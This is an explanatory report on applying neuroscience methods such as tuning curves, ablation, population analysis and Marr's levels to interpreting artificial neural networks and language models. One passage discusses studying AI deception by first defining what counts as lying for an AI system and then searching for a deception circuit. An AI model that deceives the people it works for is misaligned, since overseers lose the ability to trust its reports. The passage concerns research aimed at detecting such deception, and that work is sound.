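# Can neuroscience techniques help explain artificial neural networks as they approach the complexity of brains?

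## What are brain researchers and interpretability researchers each trying to explain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. A training procedure uses data to set the strengths of the connections, so no programmer chooses them. Networks now recognise faces, translate text and write the replies of chatbots, yet the engineers who build them can seldom explain why a network gave one answer rather than another, even though they can read every number inside it. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Neuroscientists have worked on a comparable problem in the brain for more than a century, and interpretability researchers rely on several methods that came from neuroscience or closely resemble its methods. Researchers in both fields disagree about how much those methods can explain and whether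 the methods matter more as networks grow.

### Neurons, units and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends signals on. Its signal is the spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strengths. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. Spikes look much alike, so researchers often describe a neuron by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

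A unit in a network is a drastic simplification of this cell. It takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −0.5, and b at zero, the sum is 0.5, so the activation is also 0.5. If the second weight is −2 instead, the sum is −1 and the activation is zero. A positive weight thus acts like an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight like an inhibitory one. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that the activation can represent a firing rate because it is usually non-negative. Units are arranged in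 layers, and each layer takes its input from the ones before it.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the procedure for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Engineers start with random parameters and give the network a snippet of text, from which it predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times, and nobody decides at any point what a particular unit should do.

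Most current language models are transformers, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which add information from earlier tokens to the current token's list, so that "baseball" earlier in a sentence can settle which sense of "bat" is meant. It also contains a feed-forward layer, made up of units like the one above, which works on each token's list separately. Both components read from the list and add their results to its numbers. This running sum is called the residual stream, which McCormick (2025) compares to an assembly line from input to output. After the final block, the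 network converts the sum for the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

### What a complete description leaves out

Everything in the last few paragraphs is public knowledge, and an engineer can also supply the value of every weight and activation in a given network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that someone can have all this information and still understand little about how the network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines well enough. Once the network is trained, the researchers also have a complete record of its weights and operations, but neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

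In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels of analysis: what problem the system solves and why, what steps it follows to solve it, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds numbers. One way to add is to start with the rightmost digits and carry, and either metal gears or a chip can perform that procedure. Marr's levels help identify what an explanation is missing, since someone could know every gear in an old register without realizing that it adds.

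For the brain, all three levels are partly unknown. For a language model, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, the physical level is fully known, and engineers wrote down the objective, next-token prediction, though nobody can derive from it everything the finished network does. The largest gap is in the middle, at the level of steps. Lindsay places the aim of much of systems neuroscience, the study of how groups of neurons carry out tasks, at this level too. She writes that neuroscientists rarely state their aim, but that it usually amounts to a simplified account of how a neural system transforms information. In her example, object recognition, different views of a cup and different views of a shoe evoke activity that is tangled together early in the visual pathway, and successive brain regions gradually separate the activity for cups from the activity for shoes. This account omits nearly all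 the detail of individual neurons but still lets a researcher predict what a recording in the next region should look like.

Interpretability researchers want explanations of the same kind, but for more practical reasons. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for bringing the frameworks of neuroscience into interpretability. It describes the field's goal as a human-understandable explanation of a model's outputs, and links that goal to whether people can count on a model to be fair, reliable and robust. While a neuroscientist can be content to know how the visual system works, an interpretability researcher often wants to know whether a particular network will misbehave.

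### Two projects under one name

"Neuroscience and AI" covers two lines of work that are easy to confuse. One uses artificial neural networks as models to explain the brain. Researchers train a network on a task that animals perform, such as recognising objects, and check how well its activations predict recordings from real neurons. Networks predicted responses in the primate visual cortex well enough to revive neuroscientists' interest in them. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives the example of Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses.

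The other line of research, which the rest of this report discusses, applies the methods of brain research to explain the network itself. It can succeed even if networks are not good models of the brain. Lindsay asks her readers to imagine two animals of different species that perform the same task. A good method of analysis should reveal something about each of them, and it may well reveal that they solve the task differently. But the network must meet the method's assumptions, and some methods fail this test outright. For example, studying how random fluctuations in different neurons are correlated is of little use for a network that gives identical activations each time it receives the same input. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise cautions that not every neuroscience tool is relevant to networks, or vice versa.

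The methods that carry over to artificial networks are of three kinds. In single-cell recording, researchers present many inputs and note which ones make one neuron or unit respond. In population analysis, they treat the activity of many neurons or units as a single pattern and look for information or structure that no neuron or unit shows alone. In intervention experiments, they silence, stimulate or replace part of the activity and observe the effect on behaviour.

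### How the two fields met

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the artificial unit on the physiology of neurons in 1943, and the designers of convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, borrowed from two kinds of cell that physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. Neuroscience and neural network research later drifted apart. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) called for the fields to reunite, basing their case on shared methods. Two of the three worked at the AI company DeepMind and the third at a computational neuroscience group in Munich. They reviewed the standard analyses in neuroscience and showed that machine-learning researchers were already using most of them on networks, sometimes with results that ought to trouble neuroscientists. They also concluded that better recording equipment alone would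 not produce an understanding of the brain, since full access to a network had not produced an understanding of the network.

In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI asked what would happen if researchers studied a network's individual units, and even its individual weights, and were prepared to spend thousands of hours on them. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah's group had studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in this detailed way. They reported units that responded to curves, and weights that showed how the network assembled a curve from smaller pieces. They called such a set of connected parts a circuit. Several of their tests came from visual neuroscience, such as rotating a curve step by step and recording how a unit's response fell away, and they thanked neuroscientists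 for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses" in their work. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed the reasons his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. He could record every unit, read every weight, and return the next day to an unchanged network.

The Transmitter reports that neuroscientists responded enthusiastically to the 2020 call. Olah, by then a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, appealed for help with language models in a video keynote at Cosyne 2026, the main conference of computational neuroscience. But *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog by a neuroscientist who attended, recalls that a hostile question drew applause. The blogger thought Olah's technical arguments were correct but that he had misjudged the audience, because the people who cared about intelligent systems in general had mostly left for AI already,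 and those who remained wanted to understand animals. This is one attendee's impression, but it fits the difference in aims between the fields, which remains even when they share methods.

### What would count as useful insight

If the two fields share methods, they need an agreed way to tell whether those methods have worked. The feeling of having understood is a poor guide, and Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Three more demanding standards recur in the literature.

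*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers need to explain how a network generalises, that is, how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new data. An explanation that fits only the inputs researchers derived it from does not explain this. The Transmitter cites work in which a simplified summary of a network's activity matched the network's behaviour on the training data but failed on a different kind of data.

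Another is control. Olah and colleagues propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Lindsay bases a testing procedure on the same idea. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in images with added noise, and an analysis separates its activity into one set of patterns that tracks the digit and another that tracks the noise. To test this interpretation, the researcher removes the noise patterns and runs the network again. If it now classifies digits better, the experiment has confirmed the interpretation, which otherwise remains only a story. This standard also matters for repair, since an engineer who can identify which part causes a fault may be able to fix it.

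The third standard is a description that is short but still accurate. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) recounts a success in which one sentence summarizes a great many weights. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, as people do with two eyes. By tracing the strength and sign of the weights, they found that the network worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images, although one might have expected it to seek out true ones.

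Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such sentences exist for more capable networks. They point out that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for Go. They add that a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has absorbed facts about the world that no rule could generate, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. They would rather describe the network's design, objective and learning rule, all of which are short. Their argument is strong against a short description that could do the network's job, but weaker against one that only says something true and useful about how the network does it. The temperature of a gas, for example, is informative even though it leaves out the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable, while each cell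 in a brain may be unique. To Lindsay, it seems reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations, and if extensive analysis found none, neuroscientists would have learned something important about their own prospects.

A finding can meet one of these standards and fail another. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers use a technique called activation patching to find where a language model stores a fact. They run the model on one prompt, record the activations of certain components, and insert those activations while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer changes accordingly, they conclude that those components store the fact. Yet even when the evidence for one location is strong, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of the fact by altering a different part. The work meets the standard of control because the researchers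 changed the model's answer as they intended. But "the fact is stored here" fails as a short description, because it wrongly implies that edits elsewhere would leave the fact unchanged.

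## Why might larger networks call for the methods of neuroscience?

Arguments for studying artificial networks with the methods of neuroscience often start from the networks' size. At a workshop on artificial intelligence at New York University in March 2023, speakers described making lesions in networks and probing them, much as physiologists do with brains. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* links this vocabulary to a claim that the most advanced AI systems now rival natural brains in size and complexity. Size and complexity are different properties, and even the claim about size is true for only some brains.

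### How large is "brain-scale"?

Estimates usually put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Most of an artificial network's parameters set the strength of a connection, so it is natural to compare them with synapses. Comparing parameters with neurons would overstate the network's size relative to the brain, because each neuron has many connections.

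Developers of leading models often keep the sizes secret, but the French company Mistral gives a figure of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, which it released as a preview in October 2026. That is about 1% of the lower synapse estimate and 0.1% of the higher one:

1.05 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.01  and  1.05 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.001

Mistral has since published the weights, so outside researchers can examine every one of them. Some open models are larger. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI reached 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which is between 0.3% and 3% of the number of synapses in a human brain.

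Neither model uses all its parameters at once. Both are mixtures of experts, networks that contain many alternative subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. Mistral Large 4 uses four of 128 experts at each step, plus one that every token passes through, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's documentation lists 49 billion active parameters per token, while news.at cites 52 billion from the model card. Either figure is about 5% of the network. A fair comparison with the brain would then need a count of the synapses in use at one moment, which is much harder to estimate than the total.

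Some artificial networks are already much larger than the nervous systems of small animals. *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter defending very small models, cites Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters that researchers used to imitate human behaviour in psychology experiments. By number of connections, Centaur is about 10 million times larger than a roundworm's nervous system and 1,000 times larger than a fruit fly's. The essay also compares LeNet, an early image-recognition network that had 60,000 parameters in 1998, with Llama 3, which had 70 billion in 2024, more than a million times as many. A model would still have to be about 36 times larger than Kimi K3 to reach the lower estimate for the human brain.

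### Why size is a poor measure of complexity

These ratios treat a parameter and a synapse as equivalent, which they are not. Experience and chemistry can also adjust many other properties of biological circuits, such as the threshold at which a neuron fires and the speed of its signals. For this reason, The Transmitter's essay says its figures probably overstate the gap between Centaur and the animals. A neuron is also more complex than a unit, because its input branches can transform signals before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a single cortical neuron as a deep network, one with several layers of units. If one neuron can compute as much as many units, the human brain is larger than its synapse count suggests.

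A transformer applies the same weights to every token in a text, while a synapse acts only at its own junction. A parameter therefore does more than a synapse in this respect but less in others, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. The 1% figure is useful for rejecting the claim that today's published models match the human brain part for part, but it does not measure how close they are to it in other ways.

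A network's complexity depends on its training as well as its size. In the abstract for his talk *Interpretability*, Josh Batson (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, compares a network before training to a physical system, which mathematicians can model with field theory and random matrices. After training, he thinks, it is more like a biological system, full of accidents of its history and oddities of the world it learned from, along with robust structures that support general behaviour. The network has the same number of parameters before and after training, so training must have added the structure that needs explaining. Size alone does not produce such structure, but a larger network gives training more room to build it.

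### The argument from size

The argument for borrowing from neuroscience would be in trouble if it needed networks to equal the human brain. It needs something weaker, which four premises can express:

1. As networks grow, researchers can no longer explain them unit by unit.
2. Brains present researchers with the same problem.
3. Neuroscience has methods that make progress on this problem.
4. Those methods do not depend on anything peculiar to brains.

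If all four claims are true, the methods of neuroscience should become more useful as networks grow. The argument does not depend on networks working like brains.

In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, Zhonghao He and colleagues argue that the growth of networks to many billions of parameters has made it very hard to relate their internal structure to their behaviour. This problem is familiar from the study of the brain, and they say both kinds of system need analysis at several levels, with different tools for each. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, put less weight on size. In their view, interpretability researchers have made some of the same conceptual mistakes as brain researchers before them, such as treating the location of a function as an explanation of it,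 and can borrow the remedies. They intend their framework for networks of any complexity, though they expect it to help most in studies of the more complex ones.

Some of these arguments come from the same people. Grace Lindsay is a senior author of the paper by He and colleagues, and Wes Gurnee, another co-author, titled his 2025 doctoral thesis *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*. Chris Olah made the case more personally in his Cosyne keynote.

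### Can researchers explain a large network part by part?

Examining every parameter of Mistral Large 4 for one second each would take a person more than 33,000 years. Interactions between parts make a network even harder to understand. *Not playing around* describes a network with just one unit between input and output in which silencing one part at a time did not give an accurate picture of how the network worked, so the researchers had to silence parts in combination. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so 40 parts allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

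One objection is that computers can do the reading instead of people. Gurnee's *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* compared language models that started training from different random parameters. It measured how closely the activations of each unit in one model followed those of units in another over large collections of text, and found that between 1% and 5% of units had counterparts across models. Many of these had a clear interpretation, and Gurnee sorted them into families. The comparison covered every unit in a network without anyone having to inspect them one by one. Other researchers have automated the search for circuits.

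Yet a computer needs instructions about which parts to describe. Vilas and colleagues point out that some researchers expected to find meaningful representations in single units, while later evidence suggested that networks may store features as directions across many units. A program that labelled every unit would have made the same mistake on a large scale. By Gurnee's measure, at least 95% of the units had no counterpart in other networks, so a description of them in one network would not carry over to the next. Some theoretical results also suggest that computing explanations at the finest scale may be infeasible in large models.

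Another way around the problem is to develop methods on toy networks, where researchers can check the answer, and then add complexity, as The Transmitter's essay recommends. The method of silencing parts in combination began on toy networks, and its inventors later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. Vilas and colleagues are more wary, because most such work assumes without any guarantee that a strategy will carry over from toy problems to the abilities people care about. The essay acknowledges that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects across the layers of a deep visual network.

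The claim about growth is therefore convincing for a complete account in terms of individual units, but it does not rule out an automated search for larger, better-chosen parts. Researchers would then have to decide what those parts should be, a question neuroscientists have argued about for decades.

### Do brains pose the same problem?

Vilas and colleagues argue that interpretability and cognitive neuroscience in principle differ only in the material they study. Researchers in both fields try to identify a system's abilities, find the mechanisms that produce them, and describe those mechanisms in terms people can understand.

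Olah gave two reasons at Cosyne. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so this account relies on an attendee's blog, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, which was written from notes. Olah said that brains and language models both have neurons, and that because language models are easier to study, researchers who can't understand them probably can't understand the brain either. The shared word "neuron" is weak evidence of similarity, because a network's unit is a drastic simplification of the cell. The blogger gives a better reason for the comparison, which is that both systems tend to spread information over many cells or units, making them hard to understand in the same way.

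Olah also rejected the idea that language models merely repeat what engineers feed them. He said that past a certain point, a network can improve its predictions only by acquiring some understanding of what the text is about. The blogger compares this to optimising a machine to stay in the air. Better springs and parachutes help for a while, but eventually the machine has to fly. If Olah is right, a larger network may contain new kinds of mechanism as well as more of the old ones, and researchers would have to explain the new kinds from scratch.

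Sceptics can reply that neuroscience is hard mainly because brains are hard to observe, and that many of its methods exist to make up for this. Researchers can inspect an artificial network fully, as Olah himself stressed in 2021. Engineers also choose the network's objective, while neuroscientists have to infer one for each region of the brain.

These advantages are large, but they leave much of the problem unsolved. Full access spares researchers from estimating activations and weights, but it does not show which description of them is useful, as Lillicrap and Kording found with networks whose every number they could read. As for the objective, He and colleagues compare next-word prediction with the evolutionary objective of producing offspring. A biologist who knows that objective must still find out how an animal forages or recognises its kin, just as an engineer who wrote down a language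 model's objective must still find out what the model has learned to do. Batson, whose team has access to Anthropic's own models, wrote in August 2026 that the field lacks a strong theory of how the data, the model and the training procedure give rise to the structures researchers find. Brains and networks therefore share one part of the problem of neuroscience, which is finding the right description once the measurements have been made.

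### How levels of analysis might help

Marr's three levels suggest why a description need not grow with the system. The cash register's algorithm depends on whether the machine represents numbers in decimal or binary, not on how many gears or switches carry it out. The instructions for adding would be the same length even if the register had ten times as many parts.

Vilas and colleagues apply the same scheme to a language model that completes the phrase "The capital of France is". The table shows their candidate explanation beside the cash register example.

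| Level | Cash register | Language model recalling a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: what does the system do, and why? | Adds prices to find the total | Takes a subject (France) and a relation (capital) and supplies the missing attribute (Paris) |
| Algorithm: by which steps? | Adds digits from right to left and carries | Raises the scores of words associated with France and with capitals, combines the scores, and picks the highest |
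| Implementation: in which parts? | Gears or a chip | Feed-forward or attention layers |

One proposal adds a level of primitives, the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms, between the algorithm and the implementation. Its candidate primitive is a pair of vectors, or lists of numbers. One vector, the key, detects a pattern in the input, such as a mention of France. The other, the value, adds associated information, such as a higher score for Paris, to the running sum. Researchers have found pairs like this in transformers trained on different kinds of task, so the same primitive might help explain several abilities.

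The levels also constrain one another. A proposed algorithm must be one that the network's parts can carry out, and the parts are hard to understand until someone proposes what they might be doing. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood each circuit's role better only after working out which computational steps speech requires. Vilas and colleagues suspect that interpretability researchers skipped this stage when studying factual recall. If researchers had first proposed a sequence of steps and matched it to the circuit, they speculate, it might not have been a surprise that editing a fact where it seemed to be stored did not work as expected.

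As a harder case, He and colleagues consider deception. They propose that researchers settle what counts as lying for an AI system, and which inputs lead it to lie, before looking for a deception circuit. Researchers should ask only afterwards how the model represents both the truth and an intention to mislead, and whether those representations sit in a few components or spread across many. They judge that most interpretability research up to 2024 had started with the components and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

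György Buzsáki argues against starting at the top, because terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and may not match anything in the brain. He would have researchers first document what neurons do and then ask what functions that activity could serve. Similarly, the word "deception" might lead researchers to look for a human mechanism that a language model does not have. Both groups of advocates acknowledge this debate, and Vilas and colleagues conclude that researchers have to work from both ends. The scheme also does not guarantee that a short algorithm exists. It works well for a cash register because an engineer designed the machine around a known procedure, whereas a network is trained without such a plan.

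### Circuits or populations?

Researchers who agree on the level of explanation can still disagree about its form. In 2021, the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two traditions, which they named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, who built a model of memory.

A Sherringtonian explanation accounts for a behavior by describing particular cells and the connections between them. When a doctor taps a patient below the knee, the tap stretches a muscle, which makes a sensory neuron fire. That neuron excites a motor neuron, and the leg kicks. Following this chain is enough to understand the reflex. Circuit research on artificial neural networks, including the work of Olah and colleagues on curve detectors, belongs to this tradition.

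A Hopfieldian explanation starts from the whole population of units. If a layer has 10,000 units, their activations at one moment form a list of 10,000 numbers, which defines a single point in a 10,000-dimensional space. The point moves as the system works. In Hopfield's model, a memory is a location in this space. A partial reminder places the system near that location, and it then settles into the complete memory. The explanation describes these locations and movements and can leave out which units connect to which. According to He et al., representation engineering, a family of techniques that find and alter the directions in which a network represents concepts, comes from this tradition.

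The choice between studying circuits first and studying representations first matters more as networks grow. Two fully connected layers of 10,000 units have 100 million weights between them, and a researcher who starts with circuits must find the few that matter. A direction in one of those layers takes only 10,000 numbers to specify and may correspond to a concept people recognise.

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, chose the population approach for this sort of reason. They wanted to explain how language models judge jealousy and considered circuits too microscopic for a psychological concept. They had a language model write pairs of short stories that differed in one factor, such as whether a rival had outdone the main character, and took the average difference in a model's activations between the paired stories as the direction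 for that factor. Their results in eight models from three families suggested that the models represent jealousy as a weighted combination of the rival's superiority and the importance of the contest to the character's sense of self. Pushing activations along these directions changed the models' judgements of jealousy. The experiment supports a claim about which considerations influence the judgement, but it doesn't explain how the layers detect a rival's superiority, which a circuit-first researcher would regard as the real question.

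Brain researchers have faced the same trade-off. Psychologists had long suspected that the brain must cut continuous speech into segments before it can recognise words. According to Vilas and colleagues, neuroscientists studying how it does so found it useful to ignore the detailed connections between neurons and look at rhythms in the activity of large groups of them. This abstraction worked because it suited the operation they wanted to explain, though explaining a different operation might have required the detailed connections.

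### Has neuroscience made enough progress to be worth copying?

The best evidence against borrowing from neuroscience comes from C. elegans, a worm about a millimetre long. Biologists have mapped all of its roughly 300 neurons and their connections. But He and colleagues, citing an earlier critique by Krakauer and others, note that the map was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. If neuroscientists could not explain the behaviour of so small an animal from a complete wiring diagram, they may seem unlikely to help explain a network with a trillion parameters.

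Larger mapping projects fared no better by this standard. Supporters of efforts such as the Human Connectome Project hoped that a detailed enough map would explain mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues quote a verdict that these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", and they offer two reasons. The first is that circuits and functions rarely correspond one to one, so researchers cannot infer the functions directly from the map. The second is that nobody can explore every part of a brain without assumptions about where to look, and researchers who believe they have no assumptions do not test the ones they have.

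At the 2023 workshop, Lindsay, herself a neuroscientist, proposed merging neuroscience, AI and the related sciences into a single field called "neural systems understanding", and she told her colleagues that neuroscience would gain the most. Neuroscience is more than a century old and, in her opinion, "is not delivering". She had expected that engineers who built artificial neural systems would be able to come to neuroscientists for answers. The Cosyne blogger lists similar doubts and cites a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording in which the usual methods of neuroscience failed to explain a microprocessor.

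Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the worm counts only against the hope that a wiring diagram will explain behaviour by itself. Interpretability researchers already start with the equivalent of that diagram, including the exact strength of every connection. Although neuroscientists have not solved this problem for brains, they can warn from experience that researchers with such a diagram still need a theory of what the system is doing.

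Neuroscience also has successes to offer, such as its work on how people locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and behavioural experiments in the 1930s established that people use this delay to locate sounds. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism in which slow-conducting nerves measure the delay and the position of a cell within an array represents it. Zhonghao He and colleagues credit later anatomical, physiological and behavioural studies with significant progress on the mechanism. Researchers knew what the system had to compute before they looked for the parts that compute it, which is the order Marr recommended.

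Sound localisation, though, is a narrow ability with an input that physicists can measure in microseconds. No neuroscientist has explained a conversation in comparable detail. Neuroscience has made progress on well-defined functions but has a poor record on whole behaviours, even in small animals. This supports using its methods for specific questions about a language model, such as how it recalls a capital city. It gives much less reason to expect an account of the whole model, which the argument from size seemed to support. Consistent with this, Lindsay recommends her field's tools to interpretability researchers but expects neuroscience to benefit more from the exchange, because neuroscientists can run tests on networks that they cannot run on animals.

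### Do the methods depend on what is peculiar to brains?

Some neuroscience methods clearly do not require a network to be as complex as a brain. In psychophysics, researchers present controlled and often unnatural stimuli and measure the responses, without assuming anything about how the subject works inside. In one such experiment, described by He and colleagues, Geirhos and others made images with mismatched shapes and textures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Image-recognition networks relied more on texture than on shape. Later work suggested that the networks had acquired this bias from their training data rather than their architecture. The method worked on networks because it required only a subject that sorts pictures into categories.

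Other methods assume a biological subject. Neuroethologists study natural behaviour, such as the search for food, and use evolution as a guide to what the behaviour is for. A network has almost no innate behaviour and no ancestors in the relevant sense. He et al. admit that natural behaviour is difficult to define for such a system, and suggest that researchers instead study how a deployed model handles ordinary users' requests. They also describe how McCoy and others replace evolutionary history with the training objective. To study how a language model decodes a simple cipher, McCoy's group would first consider which output is most probable given the training data, whereas a psychologist studying a person doing the same puzzle would have no reason to start there. The group would search for a circuit that decodes ciphers in general only after that step.

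In both cases the researchers kept the form of the question but replaced a fact about animals with one about networks. How far a method carries over depends on whether researchers can make such a replacement, which they have to check separately for each method.

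## What do recordings of single units reveal?

The oldest way to study a neuron is to vary what an animal sees or hears and count the spikes. The result is a tuning curve, a graph of the neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. For example, a physiologist can place an electrode beside a neuron in the visual cortex, show bars of light at different angles and record the firing rate for each. The response to the same bar varies slightly, so the physiologist shows each angle repeatedly and averages the results. If the neuron fires an average of 40 spikes per second at 45 degrees, 15 spikes at 30 and 60 degrees, and 2 at all other angles tested, its tuning curve peaks at 45 degrees. A narrower peak means a more selective neuron.

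Recording from a unit is simpler. The researcher feeds the same pictures to the network and reads off the unit's activation. One showing per angle is usually enough because the response to a given picture does not vary. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations, so researchers generally count the map as one unit and average over it.

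A tuning curve covers only the property that the researcher chose to vary. To find out what activates a unit most without guessing in advance, researchers can run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that produce the strongest response. They can also construct an image through activation maximisation, in which a computer adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. This is possible because the computer can calculate each pixel's effect from the network's weights. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of these images, especially those for units in the middle layers, match nothing people have a word for.

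### From edges to people

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1959 that some neurons in the visual cortex, which they called simple cells, respond to an edge at a particular place in the visual field. Later recordings suggested that neurons further along the visual pathway respond to larger areas and more complex shapes, and that their responses depend less on the exact appearance of the object.

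Concept cells are at the far end of this progression. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including some from the film "Catwoman", and to her written name. According to *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), a press release on the study, a cell in another patient responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". It also responded to pictures of the Baha'i Temple. Without those pictures in the test set, the cell would have seemed to respond only to the opera house, and nobody can test a cell on everything a person knows.

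Image networks show a similar progression from edges through textures to objects. The curve detectors of Olah's group come early in it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit in a later layer that responds to beds. The network had been trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, such as bedroom and youth hostel. Its training labels named places rather than objects, so it learned to detect beds because this helped it classify places, without any labels for beds.

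*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares concept cells to "cat neurons" in vision networks and a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. The comparison is fair for units in the middle of a network but poor for units in the final layer of an image classifier. Training forces each final-layer unit to respond to one category, so its selectivity reveals nothing about how the network works.

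### Does a network need its selective units?

It is tempting to assume that a unit with a clear preference does important work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image networks: a small one that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer one that recognised ten kinds of object, and a 50-layer one that learned from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They adapted a measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For each unit they found the class of image with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average activation for all other classes, μ_rest:

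selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose average response is 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If selective units mattered more, selectivity and damage would rise together. In the digit network, the rank correlation was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the ten-object network it was −0.428, so losing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. They concluded that methods that focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

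However, Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and a unit can instead be selective for a feature that many classes share. A curve detector responds to curves in cups, wheels and faces, so it scores low for class selectivity even if its tuning curve has a sharp peak. They acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for such features.

Zhou and colleagues found a second limitation, which is that overall accuracy can miss severe damage to individual classes. When they silenced the bed unit, the network's overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The average barely changed because these were only two of 365 classes. For more than half the units in the same layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. As a control, the researchers rotated the layer's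 axes at random and removed arbitrary directions instead of units. This did less damage to individual classes, so the units really were specialised.

Zhou and colleagues also reported what they called a strong correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any one class. Barrett and colleagues, who include Morcos, put the correlation at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. It is negative because larger drops are recorded as lower numbers. "Relatively weak" is the better description, since a rank correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some selective units are critical for one class, but many are not critical for any.

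Silencing single units can also mislead, because a network may hold several copies of the same information, and each copy looks unimportant when researchers remove it alone. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity in all units. They then checked whether the network could still learn its task. In one network, they cut selectivity to about two-fifths of its usual level without any loss of accuracy, and to a twentieth with a loss of about 2%. In another, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

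Image classifiers therefore do not need class-selective units, though an ordinary classifier may still use the ones it has. Recording shows what excites a unit, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether the network relies on that unit.

### Why would one neuron respond to several things?

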